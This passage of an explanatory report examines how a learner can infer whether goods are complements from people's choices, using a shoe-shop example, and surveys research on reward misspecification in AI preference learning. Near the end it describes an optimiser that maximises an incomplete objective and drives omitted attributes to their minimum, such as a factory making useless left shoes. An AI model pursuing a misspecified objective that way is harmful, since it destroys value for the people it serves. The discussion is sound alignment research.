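The ratio is above 1 for complements and below 1 for substitutes, whatever the value of β. *Stochastic Complementarity* (Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü, 2014) states the result in terms of correlation: with two goods and this kind of noise, a person takes A more often when she takes B than when she doesn't if and only if the two are complements.

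The table applies the three tests to the three utility functions, assuming that the customer is neutral towards risk and that β is 0.5.

| Utilities of nothing, A, B, both | Price of B without A, with A | Average utility of "both or neither", "one or the other" | How often she takes A without B, with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | $2, $9 | 5, 1.5 | 62%, 98% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | $2, $2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 62%, 62% |
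| 0, 1, 2, 2.5 | $2, $1.50 | 1.25, 1.5 | 62%, 56% |

The percentages in the last column show how often she takes A when she leaves B and when she takes B. A learner would need more than a thousand observed choices to tell 62% from 56% reliably here. Under the first function, she takes both items about 97% of the time, so the learner rarely sees the other choices it needs for the comparison.

All this assumes that the exponential formula is right. Manzini and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes overlooks options and takes the best one she notices. Suppose she notices each of the three non-empty bundles half the time, independently, and ranks both items above B alone and B alone above A alone. She then takes both 50% of the time, B alone 25%, A alone 12.5% and nothing 12.5%. Her choices are the same whether her utility for both is 10, 3 or 2.5, because she uses only the ranking.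 But she takes A 67% of the time when she takes B and 50% of the time when she doesn't, so a learner that assumes noisy rationality will infer that the items are complements, even though this pattern comes from her inattention.

Econometricians have tried to use weaker assumptions. *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (2023) assumes no formula for the noise and compares the choice probabilities of the same people at different times, which also helps to avoid mistaking lasting differences in taste for complementarity. Because it assumes less, the method may yield a range of possible values where the exponential formula would give a single number. *Semiparametric Discrete Choice Models for Bundles* (2023) describes a similar result by Allen and Rehbeck, who could only partly determine complementarity between two goods.

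### Defining complements by prices

Introductory economics textbooks define complements without using utilities. Two goods are complements if people buy more of one when the other becomes cheaper. In *On Behavioral Complementarity and Its Implications*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya work out exactly which purchases this definition allows when a shopper has a fixed budget and there are two goods.

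Suppose a shopper has $12 a week for bread and cheese. In one week bread costs $1 and cheese $2, and she buys eight units of bread and two of cheese. In another week the prices are swapped, and she buys two units of bread and eight of cheese. Now suppose both cost $1 and the goods are complements for her. Only cheese is cheaper than in the first week, so she would buy at least eight units of bread. Only bread is cheaper than in the second week, so she would buy at least eight units of cheese. That would cost at least $16, which is more than she has, so the goods are not complements for her.

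The general rule is that the shopper must be able to afford a bundle containing the larger of her two purchases of each good, at the lower of each good's two prices. The second rule is that if she can still afford her old bundle after one good's price rises, she must not buy less of the other good. Chambers and colleagues prove that the definition requires nothing more of a rational shopper than passing these two checks on every pair of observations.

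An ordinary shopping record can therefore violate the price-based definition, but not supermodularity. The bread and cheese purchases do so, yet a supermodular utility function explains them. A shopper who always spent half her budget on each good would just pass the first check. She would buy six and three units, then three and six, and six of each would cost exactly $12.

Two goods can also meet the definition of complements when utility has no interaction term. For example, someone who wants a roughly fixed amount of bread spends less on it when it gets cheaper and may put the savings towards cheese. Bread and cheese then count as complements, even if her utility is just the sum of a bread part and a cheese part. In that case, a learner would be wrong to infer from her purchases that cheese improves bread. Chambers and colleagues find that an additive utility of this kind meets the definition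 exactly when each part levels off at least as fast as a logarithm.

If the shopper's income comes from selling goods she already owns, the definition becomes far stricter. Imagine that she owns exactly the bundle she wants, four units of each good, and bread becomes cheaper relative to cheese. She can still keep what she has. She won't switch to less bread and more cheese, because she could have afforded any such bundle before and turned it down. Nor can she switch to more bread and less cheese, because the definition says that her consumption of complements moves in the same direction. She must keep four of each at any prices whatsoever, as she would with left and right shoes. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for continuous preferences in which more of both goods is always better, the only possible form is

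u = min{f(bread), g(cheese)}

where f and g are increasing functions. This is nearly the formula for perfect complements, except that the ideal proportions may change as the amounts grow. A definition that covers bread and cheese in one setting can thus shrink to something like shoes in another, simply because of where the money comes from.

With three goods, the price test can give the wrong answer even in obvious cases. Chambers and colleagues repeat an example from Samuelson, in which people take sugar with both tea and coffee, but more with coffee. When tea gets cheaper, they switch from coffee to tea and use less sugar, so tea and sugar count as substitutes under the test. Chambers and colleagues therefore consider only two goods at a time. They suggest grouping goods into broad categories, such as meat and wine, when relative prices within each category stay fixed.

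### Complements without prices

Much of the behaviour an AI system might observe involves no prices. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a town that wants to know whether its free museum and free park are complements. They look for a criterion that uses only how often a person visits both, one or neither, and assumes nothing about why.

Two requirements seem reasonable. The first is that if a museum and a park are complements, they should remain complements when joint visits increase and single visits do not. The second, called duality, concerns opposite behaviour. Suppose museum visits go with park visits for one person, and another person has the same pattern of park visits but goes to the museum exactly when the first would have stayed away. The museum and park should then be substitutes for the second person.

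Correlation satisfies duality but violates the first requirement. Suppose someone reads both the print and online editions of a newspaper on 30% of days, each alone on 20%, and neither on 30%. She reads the online edition on 60% of the days when she reads print and on 50% of days overall, so the correlation is positive. If she starts reading both on 55% of days and neither on 5%, with each alone still at 20%, she reads online on 73% of her print days but on 75% of days overall. Reading both editions more often has made the correlation negative.

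Manzini and colleagues prove that no criterion can meet both requirements if it also treats the two goods alike and doesn't classify them as complements merely because the person rarely uses either. They propose three criteria, each of which fails at least one of these conditions. The first is correlation, the second compares joint use with the total of single uses, and the third compares joint use with the larger and smaller of the two single uses. In their figures for the *Washington Post*, 13.7% of people read both the print and online editions over five days, 44.7% read only print, 4.3% read only online and 37.3% read neither. The two editions are complements by the first criterion, substitutes by the second and independent by the third.

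Noisy rationality makes the newspaper example less paradoxical. When the reader rarely skips both editions, the formula implies that one edition alone is much better than none. With β = 1, the value of adding the online edition to nothing rises from −0.41 to 1.39, while the value of adding it to print rises only from 0.41 to 1.01. The online edition used to add more value on top of print than on its own, and now it adds less. A learner can use this explanation only if it assumes a theory of how people choose. Without one, it has no good way to decide between the criteria.

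### Choices that never come up

The shop that sells shoes only in pairs presents a more basic problem, because its customers cannot choose a single shoe. If they could, prices, gambles and choice frequencies could each reveal what one shoe is worth. Varying the price of a pair would show only what the pair is worth.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which a model trained on people's choices between chatbot answers can predict choices it has never seen. One condition, called positivity, is that every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing in the data. No dataset could cover all possible texts, so the paper also gives a weaker version. If people's preferences depend only on certain features of a text, such as its accuracy and tone, it is enough for every combination of those features to appear.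 In the shoe shop, the features are having a left shoe and having a right shoe, and the two combinations with only one shoe never appear. When two features always occur together, no method can separate their effects without further assumptions.

Strong correlation between two qualities can make a model less accurate at predicting preferences, even when the correlation is imperfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models on answers rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, using artificial preferences in which truthfulness counted for a quarter of the reward and following instructions for three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. As it rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new answers of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On answers where the two qualities tended to occur apart, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% (guessing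 would give 50%), a drop that a developer would miss by testing only on data like the training data.

They point out that unlimited data would solve this particular problem, since the correlation was never perfect. With limited data, useful examples are scarce. If half of all bundles contain a left shoe, half contain a right shoe, and the correlation is 0.9, only one bundle in twenty contains one shoe without the other. The reward in their experiment was additive, and a learner that also had to estimate an interaction term would depend even more on those rare bundles.

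Variation in the options can mislead when different kinds of people are offered different ones. Suppose a second shop sells single shoes, and most of its customers have only one foot. Someone who pooled the two shops' records would wrongly conclude that ordinary customers value single shoes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore also require that the options people are offered don't depend on unrecorded traits that affect their preferences. In another experiment, with partly synthetic labels, they simulated users who cared about helpfulness and users who cared about harmlessness. When each group wrote only prompts that suited its own concern, all three types of model they tried scored below 55% in predicting what one group would prefer on the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved as they mixed the prompts. Their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and they note that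 data from several settings may let a learner succeed under weaker conditions.

### Is selling in pairs itself evidence?

One might reply that somebody would sell single shoes if people wanted them, so a learner should infer from the lack of single shoes in shops that hardly anyone wants them.

It is reasonable to infer that goods sold only in sets are useless apart, but this evidence comes from sellers' behaviour, and its strength depends on how often sellers group goods for other reasons. Shops sell eggs by the dozen and batteries in packs of four, although a single egg is useful on its own. Suppose 90% of goods that are useless apart are sold only in sets, as are 30% of other small goods. Learning that a shop sells something only in sets then triples the odds that it is useless apart. One or two choices between a matching pair of shoes and two left shoes would provide about as much evidence,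 if the customer were fairly consistent.

Further sales add almost nothing to this evidence. A thousand customers who buy pairs from the same shop are all following its owner's one decision to sell in pairs, which other shops may have copied. We also can't infer private tastes from this habit, such as a preference for drinking a particular tea from a particular mug.

Better evidence may come from outside the shop. If someone loses her right shoe and throws away a perfectly good left one the next day, she has made a choice about a single shoe, which the shop never offered. A learner that sees her do this can tell what the left shoe was worth to her on its own.

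## What goes wrong when the learner's model leaves combinations out

If a person values two items only as a pair, a learner without interaction terms will still fit some utility function to their choices. The learner's model is misspecified, meaning that none of the utility functions the learner can consider is the person's true one. More data of the same kind can't fix this, because it only helps the learner choose among wrong models. Depending on which choices it sees, the learner may assign each item part of the pair's value or conclude that the person chooses at random.

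### Where the joint value goes

Suppose a customer can take a left shoe, a right shoe, both or neither, all for free. The pair is worth 10 to her and everything else 0. If β is 0.5, she takes the pair 98% of the time and each of the other options about 0.7% of the time. An additive learner that is given β fits these choices best by assigning each shoe a value of 8.6. It then predicts that she will take the pair 97% of the time, close to the true rate. It is badly wrong only about how often she leaves with nothing, predicting one visit in 5,700 when the true rate is one in 151. A developer could easily overlook that error, but the learner assigns 17 to the pair instead of 10, and 35 to four left shoes instead of 0.

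Other choices push the same learner towards the second conclusion. Suppose the customer chooses between a pair and three left shoes as often as between a pair and three right shoes, and always takes the pair. If the learner assumes that no shoe has a negative value, the first choice implies that a right shoe is worth more than twice as much as a left one, and the second implies the reverse, so no values fit both. If the learner can also adjust β, its best fit is β = 0, which would mean that she picks at random, even though her choices are perfectly consistent.

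### Low rationality as an alarm

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this behaviour of β as a warning in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates β together with the person's objective, instead of fixing β in advance. If β is low under every objective the robot can consider, this is a sign that its set of objectives is probably missing something. The method holds the overall size of the objective's weights constant, because doubling all the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

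In Bobu and colleagues' main illustration, a robot arm learns how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. It can consider three features of a movement: its efficiency, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's distance from a laptop. The robot inferred the right weights and the highest available β from a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table. It also inferred the right weights from a real person's less tidy demonstration, but with a somewhat lower β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. A robot in that position could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration and keep its earlier beliefs.

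A low estimate of β would alert a developer to the problem when the customer turns down three left shoes and three right shoes, but this warning can fail if the rejected options contain only two shoes. An additive learner that values left and right shoes equally predicts a 50% chance that she picks a pair over any other two shoes, whatever β is, so her consistent choice of the pair doesn't lower its estimate of β. If the record also shows her preferring a pair to a single shoe, the learner will set β high and the developer will get no warning. A developer would do better to compare predictions with choices separately for each kind of choice, which would show the learner predicting 50% where the customer takes the pair almost every time.

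Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can treat a missing feature as slight noise if one of its objectives explains the person's input fairly well, and that this happens more often as its set of objectives grows. Each input may fit some objective even when no objective fits them all, so the robot may need a lot of varied input to detect the missing feature. Likewise, in the shoe example, valuing right shoes above left ones explains why the customer rejected three left shoes, and only her other choice shows that this explanation is wrong.

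### Customers who already own the other shoe

A learner can also miss a combination because it sees only one of the items. Suppose a shop sells single left shoes for $5. Half of its customers already own the matching right shoe, so a left shoe is worth $10 to them, and it is worth nothing to the rest. With β at 0.5, 92% of the first group and 8% of the second buy one, so half of all customers do. A learner that doesn't know what people own wrongly concludes that a left shoe is worth $5 to everyone. If an assistant finds left shoes on sale for $4 and buys one for each customer, half of them gain $6 and the other half lose $4.

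Here too, the missing information looks like noise. If the shop cuts the price to $2, the share of customers who buy rises only from 50% to 63%, because most of those who own a right shoe were already buying and most of the others still have no use for a left one. To fit this weak response, the learner has to lower β from 0.5 to about 0.17. It would not have to lower β if its data included what each customer owned, because an ordinary interaction term could then capture the effect of owning a right shoe on the value of a left one.

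Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data. They prove that when there is hidden context, a learner that fits the noisy-rationality formula to comparisons between pairs of options, as in the training of chat assistants, ranks the options by Borda count. This is a voting rule that here scores each option by how often it wins against the others, averaged over the hidden context. In their example, most users of a chatbot that advises students about university admission come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, although the information helps the few who need it far more than it bothers everyone else.

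Their other main theorem is that no method can always recover the average utility of each option from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The shoe shop example gives a short proof. Suppose customers choose between a left shoe and a scarf that is worth the same to all of them. Half would take the shoe and half the scarf, whether the scarf is worth $1 or $9. The shoe's average value is $5, so it should rank above a $1 scarf and below a $9 scarf. The comparisons are identical in the two cases, so any learner must rank the shoe and scarf incorrectly in at least one of them.

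Comparisons give the same ranking as average utility if hidden context shifts each option's value independently, by amounts drawn from the same distribution, as ordinary random error might. Possessions don't shift values this way, since owning a right shoe raises the value of a left shoe by $10 but doesn't change the value of a scarf.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the learner should estimate a range of possible values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on artificial options, each with a number. Options numbered from 0 to 0.8 had a utility equal to their number, while higher-numbered options had a utility of either twice their number or zero, depending on an unseen coin toss. The higher-numbered options are much like the left shoes. Ordinary learning followed the Borda count and did not match the average utility, while the new method correctly estimated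 a wide range of values for the higher-numbered options.

They also used the method on judgements of chatbot answers, half of them by people looking for helpful answers and half by people looking for harmless ones. In one version of the method, the visible features of the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they mixed the two without labels. Choosing answers by the low end of their estimated range, rather than by a single score, reduced harmful choices. A standard model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. The best model using the low end did so for 13%, but was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers.

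For the shoe shop, the method would show that the value of a left shoe varies a great deal between customers, but not that the variation comes from owning a right shoe. It also treats the values of two options as independent. Suppose half the customers own a right shoe and the other half own a left one, so everyone needs exactly one more shoe. The method could correctly find that each kind of shoe is worth either $10 or nothing, but its model would imply that a quarter of customers want both kinds and a quarter want neither. The method can show a developer that something is missing, but the developer has to find out what.

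### Errors about how people choose

In these examples the customers followed noisy rationality exactly, and the learner was wrong or ignorant about what they wanted. A learner can also be wrong about how people choose, and most theorems about misspecification concern this kind of error. They assume that the learner can consider the true reward, so they apply to a learner that already has the interaction terms it needs.

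Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited data. A learner that assumes people always choose the best option can't tolerate any. One that assumes noisy rationality will find a reward that gives the right best course of action, as long as people sometimes take every action and take their best actions most often. But to rank all courses of action correctly, it needs people to follow the exponential formula exactly, though it can be wrong about β.

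The customer in the previous section who sometimes overlooked options is an example. A learner that assumed noisy rationality could be wrong about whether her two items were complements, but it would correctly bring her both, the option she chose most often. A wrong β is less harmful here because, with unlimited data and an otherwise correct model, it only rescales the whole utility function.

The same paper finds that almost any plausible learner needs exact information about how much people discount the future and what effects their actions have. Suppose a customer pays $6 for a left shoe today because the shop will send her the right one, free, in a month. If she hardly discounts the future, the pair's $10 value to her explains the purchase. A learner that assumes she values benefits half as much when they come a month later will calculate that the pair is worth only $5 to her today, so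 it has to give the left shoe some value of its own.

That learner was badly wrong about her discount rate. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later work. Their sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this is not guaranteed. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount rate, the learner cannot rule out a difference of about 0.5, which is very large. The same applies to errors about the effects of actions.

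Skalse and Abate also prove that if the learner's model of choice is continuous, as noisy rationality is, small changes in behaviour can produce nearly the largest possible error. For example, a customer who takes the pair 50.1% of the time slightly prefers it, and one who takes it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers the alternative. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. The scale used to measure error ignores how weak those preferences are, so it treats confusing the two customers as a large error, even though an assistant that did so would do little harm. The theorems also cover every possible reward, including ones that few people have, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of the bad cases.

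Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even when the person behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, one can construct a hypothetical person for whom this happens, by making their behaviour depart from the learner's assumptions at exactly the actions the learner observed. Real people are unlikely to depart from those assumptions in this way.

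The reassurance depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the value of something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the assumed and the actual behaviour, so a better model of behaviour lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues checked this in simulations and with recordings of ten people landing a simulated spacecraft. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers made the learner's model of the pilot less like a near-perfect pilot and more like these people, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

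The pilots' reward had only one unknown number, the position of the pad, so the experiment did not test whether a learner can recover combinations. The bound also would not help an additive learner in the shoe shop. It concerns how close the learner gets to the correct parameters, and no setting of an additive learner's parameters corresponds to what the customer wants.

### Wrong guesses about the options

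A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper and larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

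The paper simulates a robot's errors about which options a person had, using small grids where the person walks to a goal and would rather avoid lava. The median error did no harm, because the robot usually chose the same route anyway. Some errors helped, and the paper proves that the help and harm cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. The average harm was by far the greatest when the person lacked the best option and also had options that the robot didn't know about. In one such case, the person could take only two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

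Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should, if in doubt, assume that people had many options, but this can mislead a learner about combinations. Suppose a shop sells candlesticks only in pairs, though most people would be glad to have just one. Half of its visitors buy a pair and half buy nothing. A learner that assumes single candlesticks were also on sale sees that nobody ever took one, even by mistake. Under noisy rationality, that is overwhelming evidence for complements, so the learner infers that a candlestick is useless on its own, which would be correct for a shoe but is wrong here.

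### The single shoe in the wardrobe

A learner that knows all of a person's options and predicts her behaviour perfectly may still not know what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes behaviour as the result of a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For example, a woman who lost her right shoe a year ago still keeps the left one in her wardrobe, and the table lists five explanations that all predict this.

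| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Keepsakes, including this shoe | Sensibly |
| Shoes only in pairs, and a tidy wardrobe | Badly, because she puts off throwing things away |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | By taking whatever is most rewarding at once |
| To do anything but what she does | By taking whatever is least rewarding at once |

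Choosing the simplest explanation favours the absurd ones, which are the last three in the table. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last three explanations add almost nothing to that description. The first two also have to specify what she values and exactly how she goes wrong, so they are probably longer.

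A learner that ruled out those three would face another problem. Any explanation of her behaviour has an opposite, in which all her preferences are reversed and she always acts against them. The opposite explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only two minus signs longer. This also undermines the tests for complements based on prices, gambles and choice frequencies. If someone will pay $2 for B alone but $9 once she has A, we can infer that A and B are complements for her only by assuming that she is trying to get what she wants.

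The proof has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, so the result holds only for languages not designed this way. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as rational.

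Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing well, which it can't get from behaviour alone. They hope a minimal set will be enough. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

A few modest assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. If people want something, mostly choose what they want, and care about more than the bare fact of acting as they do, then the last three rows are wrong, and so are the explanations with reversed signs. The first two rows remain, and they differ on whether a single shoe has any value to her. To choose between them, a learner might check whether she also keeps broken umbrellas or is relieved when someone else throws the shoe out. It would then need further assumptions about what relief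 shows and when to trust it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give an example of such an assumption, that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. They think that writing out a full list by hand would be "prohibitively complex". A short list probably isn't enough to tell an unusual taste from a bad habit.

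### How much is at stake

The harm done by a wrong utility function depends partly on how hard a system works to maximise it. Suppose a factory has leather for 100 shoes, and pairs are worth 10 each. The best plan is to make 50 pairs, worth 500. An additive model that values every shoe at 5 also values this plan at 500, but it gives the same value to any other mix of 100 left and right shoes. If right shoes take 1% more leather than left ones, a system that maximises this model's total will make 100 left shoes, which the model still values at 500 although they are worthless without right ones.

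Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), prove a related result about objectives that omit something entirely. They consider a world with several attributes that people want more of, where resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. If a machine maximises an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and continues until it can improve no further, it will drive all the others to their lowest possible levels.

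The harm from leaving an attribute out of the objective depends on how the attributes combine. If a factory's objective includes only left shoes, it will make no right ones. This would do no harm if shoes were worth 5 each whatever their mix, because 100 left shoes would be worth as much as 50 of each. But 100 left shoes are useless to someone who needs pairs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the unmentioned attributes at their current levels, or letting people revise the objective as the machine works. The first remedy could also protect a combination that the model has missed. A factory that already makes equal numbers of left and right shoes, and is allowed to change the mix only slightly, will go on producing mostly usable pairs.

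Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about human values as a whole in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a future shaped by a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. In another example, the mind doesn't value conscious experience, so discoveries continue but nobody is there to enjoy them. He thinks several such omissions, though not all, would each be enough to leave a future with almost no value.

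In this report's terms, he claims that some human values are close to perfect complements. If a future's worth were the sum of ten equally important parts, losing one would reduce it by a tenth. With perfect complements, the smallest part limits the whole, as the number of left shoes limits the number of pairs when there are fewer left shoes than right, so losing one part would leave nothing of worth. The essay relies on examples to make this plausible, and it is hard to see what behaviour could test it, since nobody has chosen between whole futures with and without boredom.

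Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), doubts that learned values would be missing anything vital. Faces, like values, are complicated, and a face without a nose is badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs produce convincing faces with noses. This is good evidence that a flexible model can learn which parts belong together without anyone listing the combinations.

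An image generator produces faces with noses because it imitates its training photographs, nearly all of which show faces with noses. Its output is weaker evidence about what would happen if a system searched for the highest-scoring outcome. Similarly, a program that imitates ordinary shoppers will buy shoes in pairs even if it has no estimate of what a single shoe is worth. But a program that maximises an additive score, in which left and right shoes each add the same value, will buy only left shoes if they are a cent cheaper than right ones.

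## Experiments on how people infer each other's combination preferences

People routinely infer preferences for combinations. If a friend buys a bicycle frame, we expect her to want two wheels, even if we have never heard her mention wheels or seen her buy any. Psychologists study the assumptions behind these inferences by showing participants somebody's choice, asking what it reveals or what the person should choose next, and comparing the answers with the predictions of mathematical models.

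Most of this work is about single items. Children know by about 18 months that other people can like different things than they do. *The Child as Econometrician* describes later experiments in which preschoolers worked out what someone liked partly from the other things she could have taken.

### Predicting a second choice

In 2010 Bergen and colleagues tested whether adults consider how goods combine. In one of their stories, John books a Caribbean holiday and can have either four days on the beach and two on a cruise, or three on the beach and four on a cruise, for the same price. He takes the second and thinks it was the better one. The next year he has to choose either five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on a cruise. Participants said which package he should take.

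Written as quantities, John picks (3, 4) over (4, 2) and then faces (5, 5) or (8, 2). Other stories used the same quantities for different goods, so that only the relationship between the goods changed. The model uses three utility functions for these relationships:

- additive: u = α·A + (1−α)·B
- perfect complements: u = min(α·A, (1−α)·B)
- Cobb–Douglas: u = A^α·B^(1−α)

The only unknown is α, which lies between 0 and 1. In the additive function, it sets how much a unit of A is worth compared with a unit of B. For perfect complements, it sets the ratio in which the person needs A and B. If A is bicycle wheels and B is frames, α is 1/3, because two wheels go with each frame.

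Suppose that A and B are resin and hardener, which make glue only when mixed in a fixed ratio that we don't know. Then (3, 4) is worth min(3α, 4(1−α)) and (4, 2) is worth min(4α, 2(1−α)). If α is 1/3 or less, resin is the scarce ingredient in both bundles, so John would take (4, 2), which has more of it. Above 1/3, hardener limits the value of (4, 2) to 2(1−α), and (3, 4) is worth more once α exceeds 0.4. We can therefore infer from his choice of (3, 4) that he needs less than 1.5 units of resin for each unit of hardener. He will prefer (5, 5) to (8, 2) as long as he needs less than 2.5, so we can predict that preference from his first choice.

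If A and B are two brands of cherry soda, the additive function applies and the first choice reveals less. John prefers (3, 4) when 4 − α is greater than 2 + 2α, that is, when α is below 2/3. But he prefers (5, 5) to (8, 2) only if α is below 1/2. If α is 0.6, he would take (3, 4) in the first choice and (8, 2) in the second.

To predict John's choice, the model needs a starting belief about α. Bergen and colleagues used a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a smooth hump centred on 1/2. With this distribution and no noise, the chance that John takes (5, 5) is 100% for perfect complements, 93% for Cobb–Douglas and 68% for the additive function. The full model also allows for noisy rationality, but with β set to 15 this makes little difference here, because John chooses the better option 99% of the time when its utility is just 0.3 higher.

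The experiment had 480 online participants and 11 stories. Four stories involved additive goods, four involved complements and three involved Cobb–Douglas goods. Each story came in 16 versions with different quantities, making 176 questions. Each participant answered five or six, so each question had about 15 answers. Because people in a pilot had assumed that larger bundles cost more, the final stories stated that the options cost the same. The researchers dropped one story in which equal costs made no sense.

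### How well the models did

Bergen and colleagues also tried rules of thumb that don't involve utilities. The crude ratio rule treats the proportions in John's first choice as ideal and picks the new bundle closest to them. The max rule assumes he prefers one of the two goods and picks the bundle with more of it. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with participants' answers, averaged over the stories in each group.

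| Type of story | Additive | Perfect complements | Cobb–Douglas | Max rule | Crude ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (4) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Complements (4) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Cobb–Douglas (3) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Participants treated complements differently from goods whose values add up. A model that assumed additive utility for every story would have predicted their answers well for the soda-like goods but badly for most of the complements. In one complements story, however, the complements function had a lower correlation (0.69) than the additive function (0.74) or Cobb–Douglas (0.78).

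The theory did less well on the Cobb–Douglas stories. The additive function fitted two of the three better than the Cobb–Douglas function did, so there is no evidence that participants distinguished these two kinds of goods. Each story had only 16 sets of quantities, so small differences between correlations mean little. The researchers also chose β and the starting belief about α to fit the participants' answers, which somewhat inflates the utility model's fit, though they tuned the rules of thumb too.

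It is also unclear whether participants used anything like a utility function. The crude ratio rule did about as well as the complements function on the complements stories, and the max rule did about as well as the additive function on the additive ones. However, the utility functions better predicted how strongly participants favoured one bundle over the other. Bergen and colleagues suggest a sharper test using bundles of different sizes. For example, after seeing John pick (3, 4), the crude ratio rule predicts that he will choose another (3, 4) over (10, 10) because the proportions match, even though (10, 10) contains more of both goods.

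The experiment tested whether people reason about combinations in roughly the way an economist would, and for complements they mostly did. It could not show whether participants were right about John, because he is fictional.

### The model did not learn which goods were complements

The most important limitation for machine learning is that the researchers specified in the model how the goods in each story combined. They put all of its prior probability on the function they thought appropriate, so the model had to learn only α. Bergen and colleagues state that they do not try to model how someone might learn that bicycle wheels and frames are complements. The participants had to work out how the goods combined, but they could use the story and what they already knew about the goods.

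In principle, the same Bayesian method could learn this. Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities for the three functions. Ignoring noise, the probability of John's first choice is 65% under perfect complements, 74% under the additive function and 79% under Cobb–Douglas. That choice would change the functions' probabilities only slightly, to 30%, 34% and 36% respectively. If John then took (5, 5), they would become 34%, 27% and 39%. If he took (8, 2) instead, that would rule out perfect complements. A single, more informative observation could support perfect complements much more strongly than (5, 5) does.

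For example, John might choose between (10, 0) and (1, 1). If the goods are perfect complements, he always takes (1, 1). If their values add up, he takes (10, 0) unless α is below 0.1, which has a prior probability of 3%. Seeing him take (1, 1) would therefore multiply the odds of perfect complements against the additive function by about 36. It would not distinguish perfect complements from Cobb–Douglas, which also assigns zero to a bundle that lacks one of the goods.

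The third chapter of the thesis by Evans, one of the experiment's designers, continues this work. Its procedure infers a person's preferences from her choices between combinations, using the standard microeconomic functions for goods that serve the same purpose and for goods that work together. The chapter compares this procedure with data from two applications.

### When the goods are unfamiliar

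Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, ran experiments in which participants had no reason to expect combination preferences. Their model assumes that the value of a bag of sweets is the sum of the values of its sweets, and that people choose between bags with noisy rationality. It infers those values from a person's choice. In a simplified example, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2, with a 40% chance of being worth 2. If someone picks a bag containing only sweet X over one containing only A and another containing only B, the chance that X is worth 2 to her rises to 56%.

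In the first experiment, 43 students each received 47 cards. Each card showed a choice between bags of sweets, drawn as coloured rectangles, and marked the bag somebody had chosen. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X. Another 42 students sorted cards showing choices between sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body, by how strongly each choice suggested that the person tolerated one of the shocks well. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the average student ranking for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

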